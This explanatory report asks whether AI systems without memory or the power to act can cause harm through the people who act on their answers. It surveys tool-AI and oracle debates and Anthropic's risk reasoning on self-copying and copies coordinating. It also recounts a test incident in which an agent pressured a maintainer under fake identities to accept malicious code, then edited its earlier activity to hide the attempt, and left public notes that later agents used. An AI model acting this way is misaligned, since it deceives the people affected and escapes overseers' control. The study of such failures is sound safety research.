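# Can AI systems without memory or lasting plans still cause serious harm through the people who act on their answers?

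## What it means for an AI system to have no memory and no lasting plans

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Bertina and Shakeri (2026) observe in *Irresponsible Counselors* that people ask chatbots about health, money, education and their intimate relationships. In its simplest form, such a system keeps no record of earlier conversations and can affect the world only by putting words on a screen. It can cause harm only if someone reads those words and acts on them. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do damage and how to prevent it, have long disagreed about how much danger remains under those conditions. Much of the dispute is about what exactly a system loses when it has no memory and no power to act.

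### How a model produces an answer

The weights of a model are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. They then adjust the same numbers further, using sample answers and human ratings, and freeze them. When a question arrives, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The weights turn the whole string into a probability for every token that could follow:

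P(next token | all tokens so far, weights)

The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same weights can produce different answers to the same question.

None of this changes the model's weights. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), treats the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. The function keeps nothing from the first exchange, so a follow-up question needs a new prompt that contains everything from that exchange that still matters. The model therefore starts from nothing even in the middle of a conversation. Chatbots hide this by putting the earlier messages in front of each new one before the model receives it.

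Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude describes the interface as stateless and tells programmers to send the full conversation with each request. It adds that programmers can write the earlier replies themselves instead of using Claude's. The model's apparent memory of a conversation is therefore whatever text the sender chose to include.

A session is one continuous exchange during which this working text keeps growing. When the session ends, the software discards the text, including what the user said about their circumstances, the corrections the user made, and any plan the model had drawn up. The next session begins with the same weights and none of the earlier text. A system that always works this way is a stateless system.

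### Where information can sit

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three places where information can be held. Arguments about whether chatbots "remember" people tend to go wrong when people confuse the three. The model's weights hold compressed, imperfect traces of the training data. The current text holds the conversation so far and any documents the product has added to it, up to a limit called the context window. Product memory is what the service stores outside the model, such as logs, user profiles and saved notes, and feeds back into later sessions when its software selects it as relevant.

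Suppose a man tells a chatbot in March that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks in April which painkiller to buy for his back. The model's weights hold the general fact that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, but the April conversation doesn't include his warfarin use unless he mentions it again. Only product memory could otherwise supply that fact, and a stateless system has none. Forgetting prevents a system from pursuing a goal over months, but it can also make answers less safe by removing facts like this one.

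Lin uses "stateless" to mean only that the model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Training on human ratings stores habits in the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so a tendency to flatter or recommend drastic steps, for example, would appear in every session even if the model remembered nothing from earlier ones.

Companies also decide where a session begins and ends, and they can change this. Anthropic offers a trial feature that stores a conversation on its servers, where it expires five minutes after the last request. A company may also keep logs of finished sessions and train its next model on them. The new model's weights then contain some information from the old conversations, even though each version of the model was stateless while in use.

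### Two restrictions that people often run together

Calling a system "just a chatbot" implies that it cannot remember and that it can act only through a person. These are separate restrictions, and a designer can impose either one alone. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent built on a language model as the model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, carries out the commands in its output and feeds the results back in. A designer can let the harness spend money, save notes for next week, do both or do neither, and any of these four systems could be used for the same errand, such as a train journey.

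| | A person has to act | The system acts itself |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps nothing between sessions | A traveller opens a fresh chat, asks which train reaches Lyon before noon, and buys the ticket herself. | A browser assistant, started for this one job, buys the ticket with her card and keeps no trace of it. |
| Keeps notes between sessions | The chatbot has stored that she uses a wheelchair and missed a connection last month. It suggests a slower route, and she books it. | An assistant with standing access to her calendar and card books her trips every month and changes its choices after delays. |

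An oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. Its effects are human-mediated actions, meaning that they occur only because somebody acts on an output. Agents, by contrast, carry out actions themselves in pursuit of a goal. An oracle can have a long memory, so some safety proposals add resetting, which returns the oracle to its starting state after every answer.

Removing an AI system's memory and removing its power to act guard against different harms. A browser assistant with no memory could still empty a bank account in one afternoon. If an adviser has kept notes on one lonely person for a year, it knows which arguments work on them, even if it can't act itself. A safety claim about a system with both restrictions therefore does not carry over to a system with only one.

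Many leading products in 2026 have neither restriction. They keep notes about their users and act as agents that browse, write code and run it. The question of whether a system that only answers questions and remembers nothing is dangerous therefore applies to systems deliberately designed that way, or to restricted uses of other systems, such as a chat with memory turned off or an office where staff can ask a model questions but the model is not connected to other systems. Such uses remain common, and restricting a system in this way is among the first measures people think of when they worry about a powerful one.

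### How much planning fits into one session

A system with no lasting plans can still plan, and the best available measure of how much comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

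METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. This measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. Short tasks don't add up to a long one, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A session's working text can hold that record, so a model can follow a plan for as long as the text lasts.

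When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not then reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lower figures are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and reports in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For a model measured at 16 hours, the range would be from about 7 hours, which is still most of a working day, to about 37.

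The kind of task matters more. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the models attempt them as agents, with tools. An agent can run its code and see whether it fails, whereas an oracle has to wait for a person to try each step and report back. Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning to hurt people in the physical world is probably more like these tasks. Even so, one session is now long enough for an elaborate plan, which the user can copy and keep.

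### What counts as serious harm

In this report, serious harm means at least one death or grave injury, such as a fatal bleed after bad advice about painkillers. Mass casualties are a higher level of serious harm, in which one event or campaign kills or gravely injures many people. Chatbots also cause plenty of real harm that falls below this threshold. For example, a tribunal held Air Canada liable for misinformation from its chatbot, a case Lin cites to show that the company running the system remained responsible.

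The largest-scale harm is a lasting loss of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the point at which humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. People might still be alive and even prosperous. Handing decisions to machines does not by itself meet the definition, because people may keep the power to take those decisions back.

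The evidence needed differs greatly between these scales. One bad answer and one trusting reader can produce a death, while loss of control would require either very many people to defer to AI over a long period or a few people in unusually powerful positions to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step on the way to a catastrophe needs its own evidence. That matters here because a discussion that starts with a real death can easily drift to the fate of humanity without such evidence. But they also say that human misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy.

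### The chain from an answer to an injury

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of more than 200 recorded incidents, uses "chain of harm" for the series of events that connects the deployment of an AI system to the damage. For a system that works only through people, the chain has four links: the system produces a harmful output, a person accepts it, that person or someone they direct can carry it out, and nobody stops them. The harm in the painkiller case requires all four: the chatbot recommends ibuprofen, the man believes it, a shop sells it to him without a prescription, and no pharmacist or relative asks what else he is taking.

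Because all four links have to hold, the chance that a single answer leads to harm is the product of four probabilities, each assuming the earlier links have held. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a tenth of those are believed, half the believers can act, and a tenth of those who try are not stopped. Then one answer in 200,000 ends in harm, and ten million answers lead to 50 injuries. Volume can therefore produce harm at the smallest scale even when every link is weak. Mass casualties are different because few people are able to cause them and others try hard to prevent them.

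How easily the links are completed also depends on who is asking. A malicious user willingly accepts the harmful output they asked for and takes care that nobody notices. That makes two of the four links much easier to complete, so most of the protection has to come from what the system will produce and what the user can do with it. An innocent user's own judgement is one of the main defences. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to the model's capability, with many incidents involving simple, single-purpose systems. This is suggestive at best, because the incident records come from press reports, which favour striking stories, but it fits the idea that the people and institutions around a system matter a great deal.

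Three views of the remaining danger differ on what can be relied on to stop a system's answers from leading to harm. The first is that the restrictions remove most of the danger, because a system that forgets everything and can only answer cannot follow up, adapt, or get around a person who refuses. The second is that a good enough plan is dangerous whoever carries it out, since a willing or deceived person can take the actions that the system can't. The third is that the risk shifts to users and institutions, because the more they let the system decide what to do next, the less they use their own judgement to prevent harm.

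## The view that most of the danger goes when the system cannot remember or act

The classic statement of this view, by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, compares advanced AI to route-planning software. Karnofsky was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that expected powerful AI to be an agent with goals and worked on making those goals friendly to people. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected a safer kind of machine. He called it tool AI, meaning software that works out and displays options but does not carry them out.

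### Why a tool would have no reason to deceive

Karnofsky gives the example of Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, send the route to a phone or ignore it, in which case nothing more happens. The program is not trying to maximise anything that depends on drivers obeying it, so it has no reason to trick them.

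Karnofsky generalised this by comparing two sets of instructions. A tool's instructions are roughly these:

1. Using a fixed body of data D, work out which action A gives the highest value of some quantity P.
2. Show the user the calculation in a readable form, including A itself, what would probably happen along the way, and other actions that score well on P.

An agent has the same first instruction, but its second is to carry out A.

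Suppose P is the number of minutes saved on the drive to work, and both programs search for the fastest route. A program built to maximise the minutes drivers actually save could increase that number by exaggerating the traffic on every other road, because worried drivers are more likely to take the route it found. The tool has no reason to exaggerate, because it maximises P only inside the calculation and displays the result whatever the driver does next. It can still misread the question and put a bad route first, as Karnofsky accepted, but it won't change its answer to persuade a driver who objects.

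Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculating from the acting in nearly all the software of his day. IBM's Watson had competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily list its top answers with a score for each. Other researchers were discussing oracles, which they tended to picture as agents with goals, locked in a box and made to answer questions. Karnofsky distinguished these from tools, which have no goals and so don't need to be confined.

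Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool would have to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. He answered that the tool takes its data as given. If more data would help, the tool can recommend gathering it and explain why, and a person decides. Other critics expected powerful AI to come from programs that rewrite their own code, which they thought would inevitably become agents. Karnofsky saw no reason why people couldn't run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that a plan could be dangerous in itself. Commenters predicted that people would build agents anyway because agents are faster and more useful.

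Language models fit Karnofsky's definition less well than Google Maps does. A route planner computes a table of scores and then prints it. A language model produces its answer token by token, and the software need not contain anything like a list of scored options. A user who asks why it recommended something gets more generated text, which may not match how the recommendation came about. Training on human ratings weakens Karnofsky's argument further, because it favours answers that people like and so selects wording for its effect on readers. His display step was safe because nothing selected its wording that way. His argument holds up better for what happens after the answer, since a chatbot with both restrictions can't act on its own advice or return the next day to press a user who said no.

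### What resetting removes

Karnofsky assumed a system without goals. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom accepted that an oracle might have goals and asked how its operators could limit the damage. One of their precautions, which they credit to the philosopher Toby Ord, is to reset the oracle after every answer.

If an oracle keeps its memory and steers towards futures in which it stays running, it can shape Monday's answer so that by Friday people fund it better or find it harder to switch off. It gains from this because the system running on Friday is the same one, with a few more days of experience. If the operators reset it on Monday evening, Friday's system starts from the original state. Nothing particular to Monday's system survives, so that system has no future of its own to plan for.

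An oracle whose only goal is to give correct answers can cause trouble too. Suppose someone asks it on Monday how many ships will use a canal next year, and it gives an estimate that more computing power would have improved. On Tuesday a port authority asks how to modernise its harbour. If the oracle is still trying to improve Monday's estimate, it could recommend an expensive network of sensors and computers that the harbour doesn't need but that would help refine the ship count. Resetting the oracle erases Monday's question before Tuesday's arrives, so it has no earlier answer to improve.

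A stateless system has resetting built in, but the protection depends on what the system values. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom admit that resetting fails if the oracle values the existence of "some sort of OAI [oracle AI], similar to itself". Monday's system could then favour answers that benefit Friday's, which is similar to it, even though Friday's will remember nothing about it. Resetting has the same weakness when the system has any goal outside the machine, because the reset restores that goal along with everything else. It is therefore a good defence only against a system whose goals are limited to itself. The three researchers concluded that oracles are safer than agents but still dangerous.

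### Designing a system that has no goals

If the trouble comes from goals, designers could try to build a system that doesn't develop any. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose one that they call Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is one of the pioneers of the neural networks behind today's models. The system would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with a probability:

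P(Y | X)

Here Y is a statement that may be true, and X is the question and its context. People would use the answers to choose experiments, or to check whether an action another AI has proposed is likely to do harm.

Bengio and colleagues expect agency not to emerge in Scientist AI, mainly because of how they would train it. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, rewards a system for results, so the system learns to change its surroundings in ways that raise the reward. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data and could improve its score only by changing its own parameters. How people used its answers would not affect its training.

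They also want every question to have a single correct answer. By definition,

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

and if X describes something impossible, P(X) is zero and the ratio has no value. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective equally well, and a hidden goal could use that freedom to push people in a chosen direction. The designers would therefore have to screen out contradictory questions.

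An agent usually keeps a record of its goals and situation, and updates it as new observations arrive. Scientist AI would keep no such record. Each query would go to a "fresh instance", and identical queries would give the same result. These limits are stricter than those on an ordinary chatbot, which picks its words partly at random and builds up working text during a session.

The remaining argument is about the length of theories. The system's confidence in a theory is proportional to

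P(theory) × P(data | theory)

and the first factor halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. Ten extra bits that encode a goal would make a theory 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable before the system looks at any data. If the goal did nothing to improve the theory's predictions, the data would never make up the difference. Bengio and colleagues expect an elaborate goal to need many more than ten bits. There is a reason to doubt this, though. A good theory of the world has to describe people, who pursue goals all the time, so much of the description of goal-seeking may already be in the theory. Turning it to the system's own use might then cost only a few bits more. The researchers themselves say that this threat needs further study.

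They also acknowledge that some of the danger comes back if users ask for plans of action, even without a reward. Picking the plans most likely to succeed may resemble maximising a reward, and if a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search may find loopholes in them. One of their remedies is to have a second copy of the system estimate, before anyone sees an answer, whether showing it to people would cause harm. They also worry that a hidden agent could work out its situation from the wording of a question, so they advise users to avoid mentioning the AI itself where they can.

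Scientist AI is the strongest version of the view because it removes the motive for harm as well as the means, but it gives much less reassurance about the chatbots people use now. Bengio and colleagues would train the full system from scratch because a model that imitates human writing might pick up human-like agency. Their design also includes several safeguards, and a stateless chatbot has only one of them, forgetting.

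### Which harms need memory or direct action

A system can do some kinds of damage only if it can persist or act, whatever its goals are. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, examines six ways in which a model used inside the company could help bring about a later disaster, including copying its own weights out of the company, hiding flaws in code, and deliberately doing poor safety research. The table below lists these three along with a long break-in and a slow build-up of resources.

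| Harm | If the system has no memory | If the system cannot act |
|---|---|---|
| A break-in lasting weeks | It loses track of which machines it has reached, unless someone supplies the record. | A person has to run each command and report the result. |
| A slow build-up of money, accounts and computers | It cannot connect one purchase with the next. | The user owns and controls whatever the user buys. |
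| Copying its own weights to another computer | Little changes if one session is long enough. | It has no way to send the files. |
| A hidden flaw in code | Little changes, since one answer can contain the flaw. | A programmer has to accept the code and use it. |
| Deliberately poor safety research | Little changes, since each bad answer works alone. | Little changes, since advice is enough. |

The restrictions help most against self-copying. The weights fill several terabytes, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so even an agent with access would need time and would risk detection. A system that can only answer would have to persuade a person to do the copying and get past the same limits. Long break-ins depend on both memory and access. According to Redwood Research (2026), OpenAI's agents used a shared message board to coordinate when they hacked Hugging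 Face, a site where developers share AI models, over several days in the summer of 2026.

Poor safety research is at the other extreme, because a single harmful act could be as small as a wrong explanation of a bug, and the model doesn't need to remember one such act to commit another. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the bad work would have to be very frequent to matter, and its researchers watch the quality of the model's work closely. Neither reason depends on the model lacking memory or access.

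### How much Anthropic relies on limited memory

Anthropic counts limits on shared information as only one of several reasons for low risk. It argues in its report that many copies of Mythos Preview would have trouble sharing a complicated plan without anyone noticing. The same applies within one very long session, when the software has to summarize earlier text to make room for more.

The report gives the example of a copy that, while working on code, reads some text that triggers bad behaviour. To pass the behaviour on, it would have to write something that other copies later read, such as a change to shared code or an internal message. Automated monitors check these channels, and employees read them. Anthropic expects that somebody would probably see the material if it reached hundreds of copies over a few days. The argument depends more on the model's notes being readable than on the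 model forgetting, and it would fail if models learned to write in a code that monitors couldn't break. Anthropic saw no sign of this in Mythos Preview's training.

A footnote shows what copies lose when they can't confer. Suppose that n copies each have a good opportunity to attack, and that the best outcome for them is exactly one attack, perhaps because every further attempt adds a chance of being caught. If each copy attacks independently with probability p, the chance of exactly one attack is

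n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that exactly one of n copies attacks, if each attacks with probability p, is highest when p = 1/n. It is then 44% with three copies and falls to about 37% with very many. Three or more uncoordinated copies would therefore fail more than half the time, either because none attacks or because more than one does. Copies with shared notes could agree on which one should act. The calculation assumes that nothing in the copies' instructions singles one of them out.

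Anthropic is more cautious about relying on limits on action. It says that the kind of disaster it examines would be very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing everything the models did. This is close to Karnofsky's view. But Mythos Preview met neither condition. It could often do work that would take a specialist hours or days, and staff used it extensively as an autonomous agent, sometimes with little human contact. Anthropic therefore concluded that limited powers to act could not, on their own, rule out any of the six routes. Based on training checks, behavioural tests and monitoring together, it rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models. The rating covers harm that the AI causes autonomously and leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, so it is weak evidence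 about harm done through a chatbot's users.

### The attack during a British safety test

A test that went wrong in July 2026 helps separate the effect of memory from that of direct access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

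In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

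The restrictions are supposed to prevent an agent from looking for a way around a person who refuses. If Mythos 5 had proposed the same plan in a chat window, an AISI researcher would have had to open the fake accounts, write to the maintainer and submit the code, and would have had no reason to do any of that while testing a model.

The attack depended above all on direct internet access. Without it, the agent couldn't have created an account or contacted anyone outside the test, however good its memory was. Memory played a smaller part. During a long run, software summarised the agent's working text so that the agent could continue the task, and AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports that these summaries contributed to the attack. Without them, the agent would have had to fit the attack into a single context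 window. That would have been harder, but a shorter attack might still have been possible.

The agents also found a way to pass information between runs. One posted public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had left behind. Later agents found the instructions and used them. An agent that can write to the internet can keep its notes there, so removing its built-in memory achieves little unless its designers also restrict what it can do. The messages look like the case in which resetting fails because one system helps others similar to itself. AISI's explanation, however, is that the agents were trying to complete their task.

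The messages also test Anthropic's argument that people would notice a spreading plan. In April the company thought it unlikely that Mythos Preview would spread plans over the open internet, partly because few customers had access to that model. The July messages were public, but AISI was alerted by unusual traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet connections come from. The activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, so this counts against Anthropic's argument mainly for organisations with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's own.

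Blocking the ways an agent could act does seem to work. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that offered similar temptations. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six did so in more than 8%. When Mythos 5 held back, the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles. In one run it had no working email and couldn't pass the check GitHub uses to keep out automated visitors. For a model like this, blocking access is a more dependable safeguard than the model's own restraint. The percentages are less reliable, because GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that its results looked fabricated, and some of the better-behaved models often suspected that their conduct was being tested.

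Restrictions also reduce the danger only if they are actually in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The testers thought the models were contained and told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity, so such errors appear to be rare.

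The follow-up study of the July attack also compares the same model as an agent and as an adviser. The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. When left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

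This is some of the best evidence for Karnofsky's view. With the same weights and the same notes, the model often gave a correct warning when it could only answer, and went ahead with the attack when it could act. But the answers were not dependable. When asked whether the maintainer was real, every model in this part of the study gave some invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave the most. It often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Its answers also got worse the further it had gone with the task. That supports short sessions and frequent resets, but it also means that a person who asked for advice late in a long session could have received a false assurance backed by plausible reasons.

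## The view that a plan can be dangerous whoever carries it out

Karnofsky trusted the person reading a tool's plans to reject the bad ones, but his critics doubted that people could do this. If a program finds plans that no person would have thought of, its user may be unable to tell an excellent plan from a disastrous one, and a disastrous plan does just as much harm when a human carries it out. Yudkowsky (2012) made this objection in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* by asking how each part of Karnofsky's design would work.

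### What Karnofsky's program leaves unexplained

Karnofsky had also put his instructions for a tool into a few lines of pseudocode, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds AI safety research. The program turns the user's request into a utility function U, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and reports the action that scores best:

best action = the a with the highest U(prediction(a, D))

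Here a can be any possible action, and D is the tool's fixed body of data.

Yudkowsky pointed out that no program can try every possible action. Even a route planner follows promising roads first, and the faster methods guarantee only that the route is within a known factor of the best one. Finding the best answer is harder for Rubik's Cube. A program can count the moves in any given solution exactly, but in 2012 nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position. For a request as open as "work out how to do X", a program can at most be expected to find a good plan. The user's request doesn't fully determine which good plan that is, because the result also depends on which plans the search can easily generate.

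Yudkowsky counted four "magical" components in the design, meaning parts whose workings nobody had described. The program has to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, pick a plan without trying them all, and explain the plan to the user. Explaining the plan is harder than it sounds, because the true answer to why the chess computer Deep Blue moved a pawn is a tree of billions of possible continuations. He also imagined an oracle recommending a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

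A designer might then require that people understand the plan. Yudkowsky answered with an example from Viliam_Bur, a commenter on the forum LessWrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the prediction of an early death came true, so the answer gets a top score on every criterion the designer included.

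Changing the score replaces one problem with another. If only the outcome counts, the program may tell the user something false that leads to an outcome it rates highly. If the user's happiness counts, the highest-scoring plan may be to persuade the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky's point was that somebody still has to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a calculation. He did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

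The cheap cure works only if the program predicts the patient's reaction and includes it in the plan. In the comments, Karnofsky tried to rule this out by proposing a fixed procedure that would print the plan and answer questions about its effects, in wording that wasn't chosen to achieve anything. People would examine the output and adjust the program until the plans looked safe, before carrying one out by other means. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could describe the effects adequately, because every action has countless effects and somebody has to select the ones worth mentioning. Suppose one of two ways to rescue his grandmother from a burning house destroys her music collection. If the program has no information that she values the music, it won't mention the loss. It can't solve this by listing every physical change, because it would never finish.

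Karnofsky replied that ordinary software already handles this problem. Nobody could make sense of Google Maps' raw calculations, he argued, but a driver can see on the map where a route goes. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in Netflix's film recommendation contest, which blended 107 algorithms. It was very hard to work out why it recommended any particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of examining how it worked, and neither man persuaded the other.

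Chatbots have since made part of this argument out of date. They understand ordinary requests but lack the separate, fixed display that Karnofsky wanted, so Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about explanations. Even so, the cheap cure is a poor forecast of what a chatbot would tell a patient, because it assumes that the system literally searches through possible replies for the one whose effects score best.

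### Plans that people will not want to stop

*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) describes a far more capable tool that people ask to prevent human suffering. Killing everyone would achieve that, and so would curing every disease. An agent might carry out the killing, whereas a tool would list both plans, and people would choose the cure.

Armstrong expected the real list to be much longer and much worse, with pages of ways to kill or lobotomise people and perhaps no acceptable plan. He granted that even this would be useful, since the designers would learn that the program had misunderstood them and could try again. But the entries would not state their effects so plainly. A plan would tell people to fund a certain laboratory, run some code and send an email to a politician. The designers would have to judge it by the program's own summary, so safety would depend almost entirely on the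 rule for what makes a summary good. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, then a plan that alters people's minds until they agree scores very well.

He then considered what happens once people start carrying out a plan. Suppose it begins with killing Abdul and then Beatrice. An agent could continue down the list, but people would stop after a death or two, however cleverly the program had disguised the purpose. The plan would therefore fail for a tool, and a search for successful plans would discard it. The remaining plans would be ones that people can't stop or, more probably, don't want to stop until it is too late. Some of these may be bad plans that people find very appealing, even if nobody designed the program to deceive.

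A commenter objected, in line with Karnofsky's argument, that a tool only reports which plans would score well if people carried them out. The difference is between two scores for a plan A:

- expected P, given that people carry out A
- expected P, given that people are shown A

Suppose a city wants to reduce road deaths. One plan would save 100 lives but has only a 10% chance of lasting, because residents would probably give it up. Another would save 60 and has a 90% chance of lasting. If the program assumes that the city will carry out whichever plan it picks, it will choose the first. If it also predicts what residents will do, and abandoned plans save nobody, it will choose the second, which would save 54 lives on average compared with 10 for the first. Armstrong's argument applies to this second calculation, which most users would want because advice is useless if nobody follows it.

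Taking people's reactions into account isn't always sinister, either. Another commenter noted that a program that did so would never propose killing everyone, since no operator would agree. Plans that people like are often good. The danger comes from plans that people like but that aren't good, for instance because the harm falls on people nobody consulted or comes years later.

Armstrong also argued that plans that bring people back for more advice will tend to rank higher, because almost any complicated plan works better if a very capable AI supervises it. Resetting the system doesn't prevent this, because the system needs neither a wish to survive nor a memory. The plan can include instructions on what the user should write down and bring to the next session. Armstrong concluded that tool AI is only slightly safer than an agent. His conclusion assumes that the system is superintelligent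 and pursues the stated objective literally, so it is much less convincing for a system that is merely good at giving advice.

### A search with nobody in charge of it

Armstrong's argument still has a program that does the choosing, but a more radical version removes the program. Raymond Arnold's *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) paraphrases a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth about an imaginary list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work.

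Most possible plans do nothing. According to Wentworth, most of those that might work involve consequentialism, meaning that somebody or something picks each step for its expected results. Most also involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything, and he expected most to do so in ways that people would hate. Human values are more complicated to describe than consequentialism, so a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident. If respecting them meant getting ten independent yes-or-no features right, only one workable plan in 1,024 would do so by chance. The argument doesn't depend on AI, because the dangerous plans are already among the possible ones before anyone builds a system to search through them. Wentworth thinks people mistakenly locate the problem in the machine that decides rather than in the difficulty of the search.

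Arnold doubts that people could stay safe by inspecting the plans and refusing the unfriendly ones, as a careful but optimistic researcher might suggest. People may be unable to tell which plans are unfriendly, and even if they can, they may have to read a very large number before they find a good one. Training the oracle to offer only plans that seem reasonable may not help, since the plans could seem reasonable without being so.

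Wentworth's counting argument is weakest where it moves from all possible plans to the plans a real system would propose. A language model learns from human writing, where most plans for curing a disease already assume that the patients should survive, so its plans are not a random draw from all possible ones. The argument therefore matters most for tasks so hard that no human-like plan would succeed.

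### The question that the user never asks

Wentworth had earlier described how review can fail when neither the system nor its user means any harm. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (Wentworth, 2020), he asks an imaginary future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, he shares it online, and the world gets clean power. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, though the model would have answered that they could. Soon anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home, and it is too late to withdraw the plans.

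The physics is invented, and nothing close to a working generator of this kind exists. Wentworth is concerned with who is responsible for safety. A table saw is safe if its operator uses it safely, which is usually good enough because everyone can see what the blade does. But people want powerful AI for problems they don't understand well, where they won't know what to ask.

He adds that a designer has to think of a danger once, whereas users have to think of it every time. If one request in 10,000 involves a serious danger that the user overlooks, then over n requests the chance of at least one such oversight is

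1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% after 10,000 requests and more than 99% after 50,000. One commenter replied that the rate need not stay fixed. Accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned from earlier mistakes, and if the rate keeps falling fast enough, the total number of disasters stays limited. That is a fair reply for accidents that people can survive and study, but it helps less with a design that can arm anyone who downloads it.

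Training on human writing can make the oversight more likely. Another commenter supposed that 99% of the people who invented such a generator would realize it could be used as a bomb and keep quiet, while the other 1% would miss the danger and publish. A model that imitates published articles would then write an article that misses the danger too.

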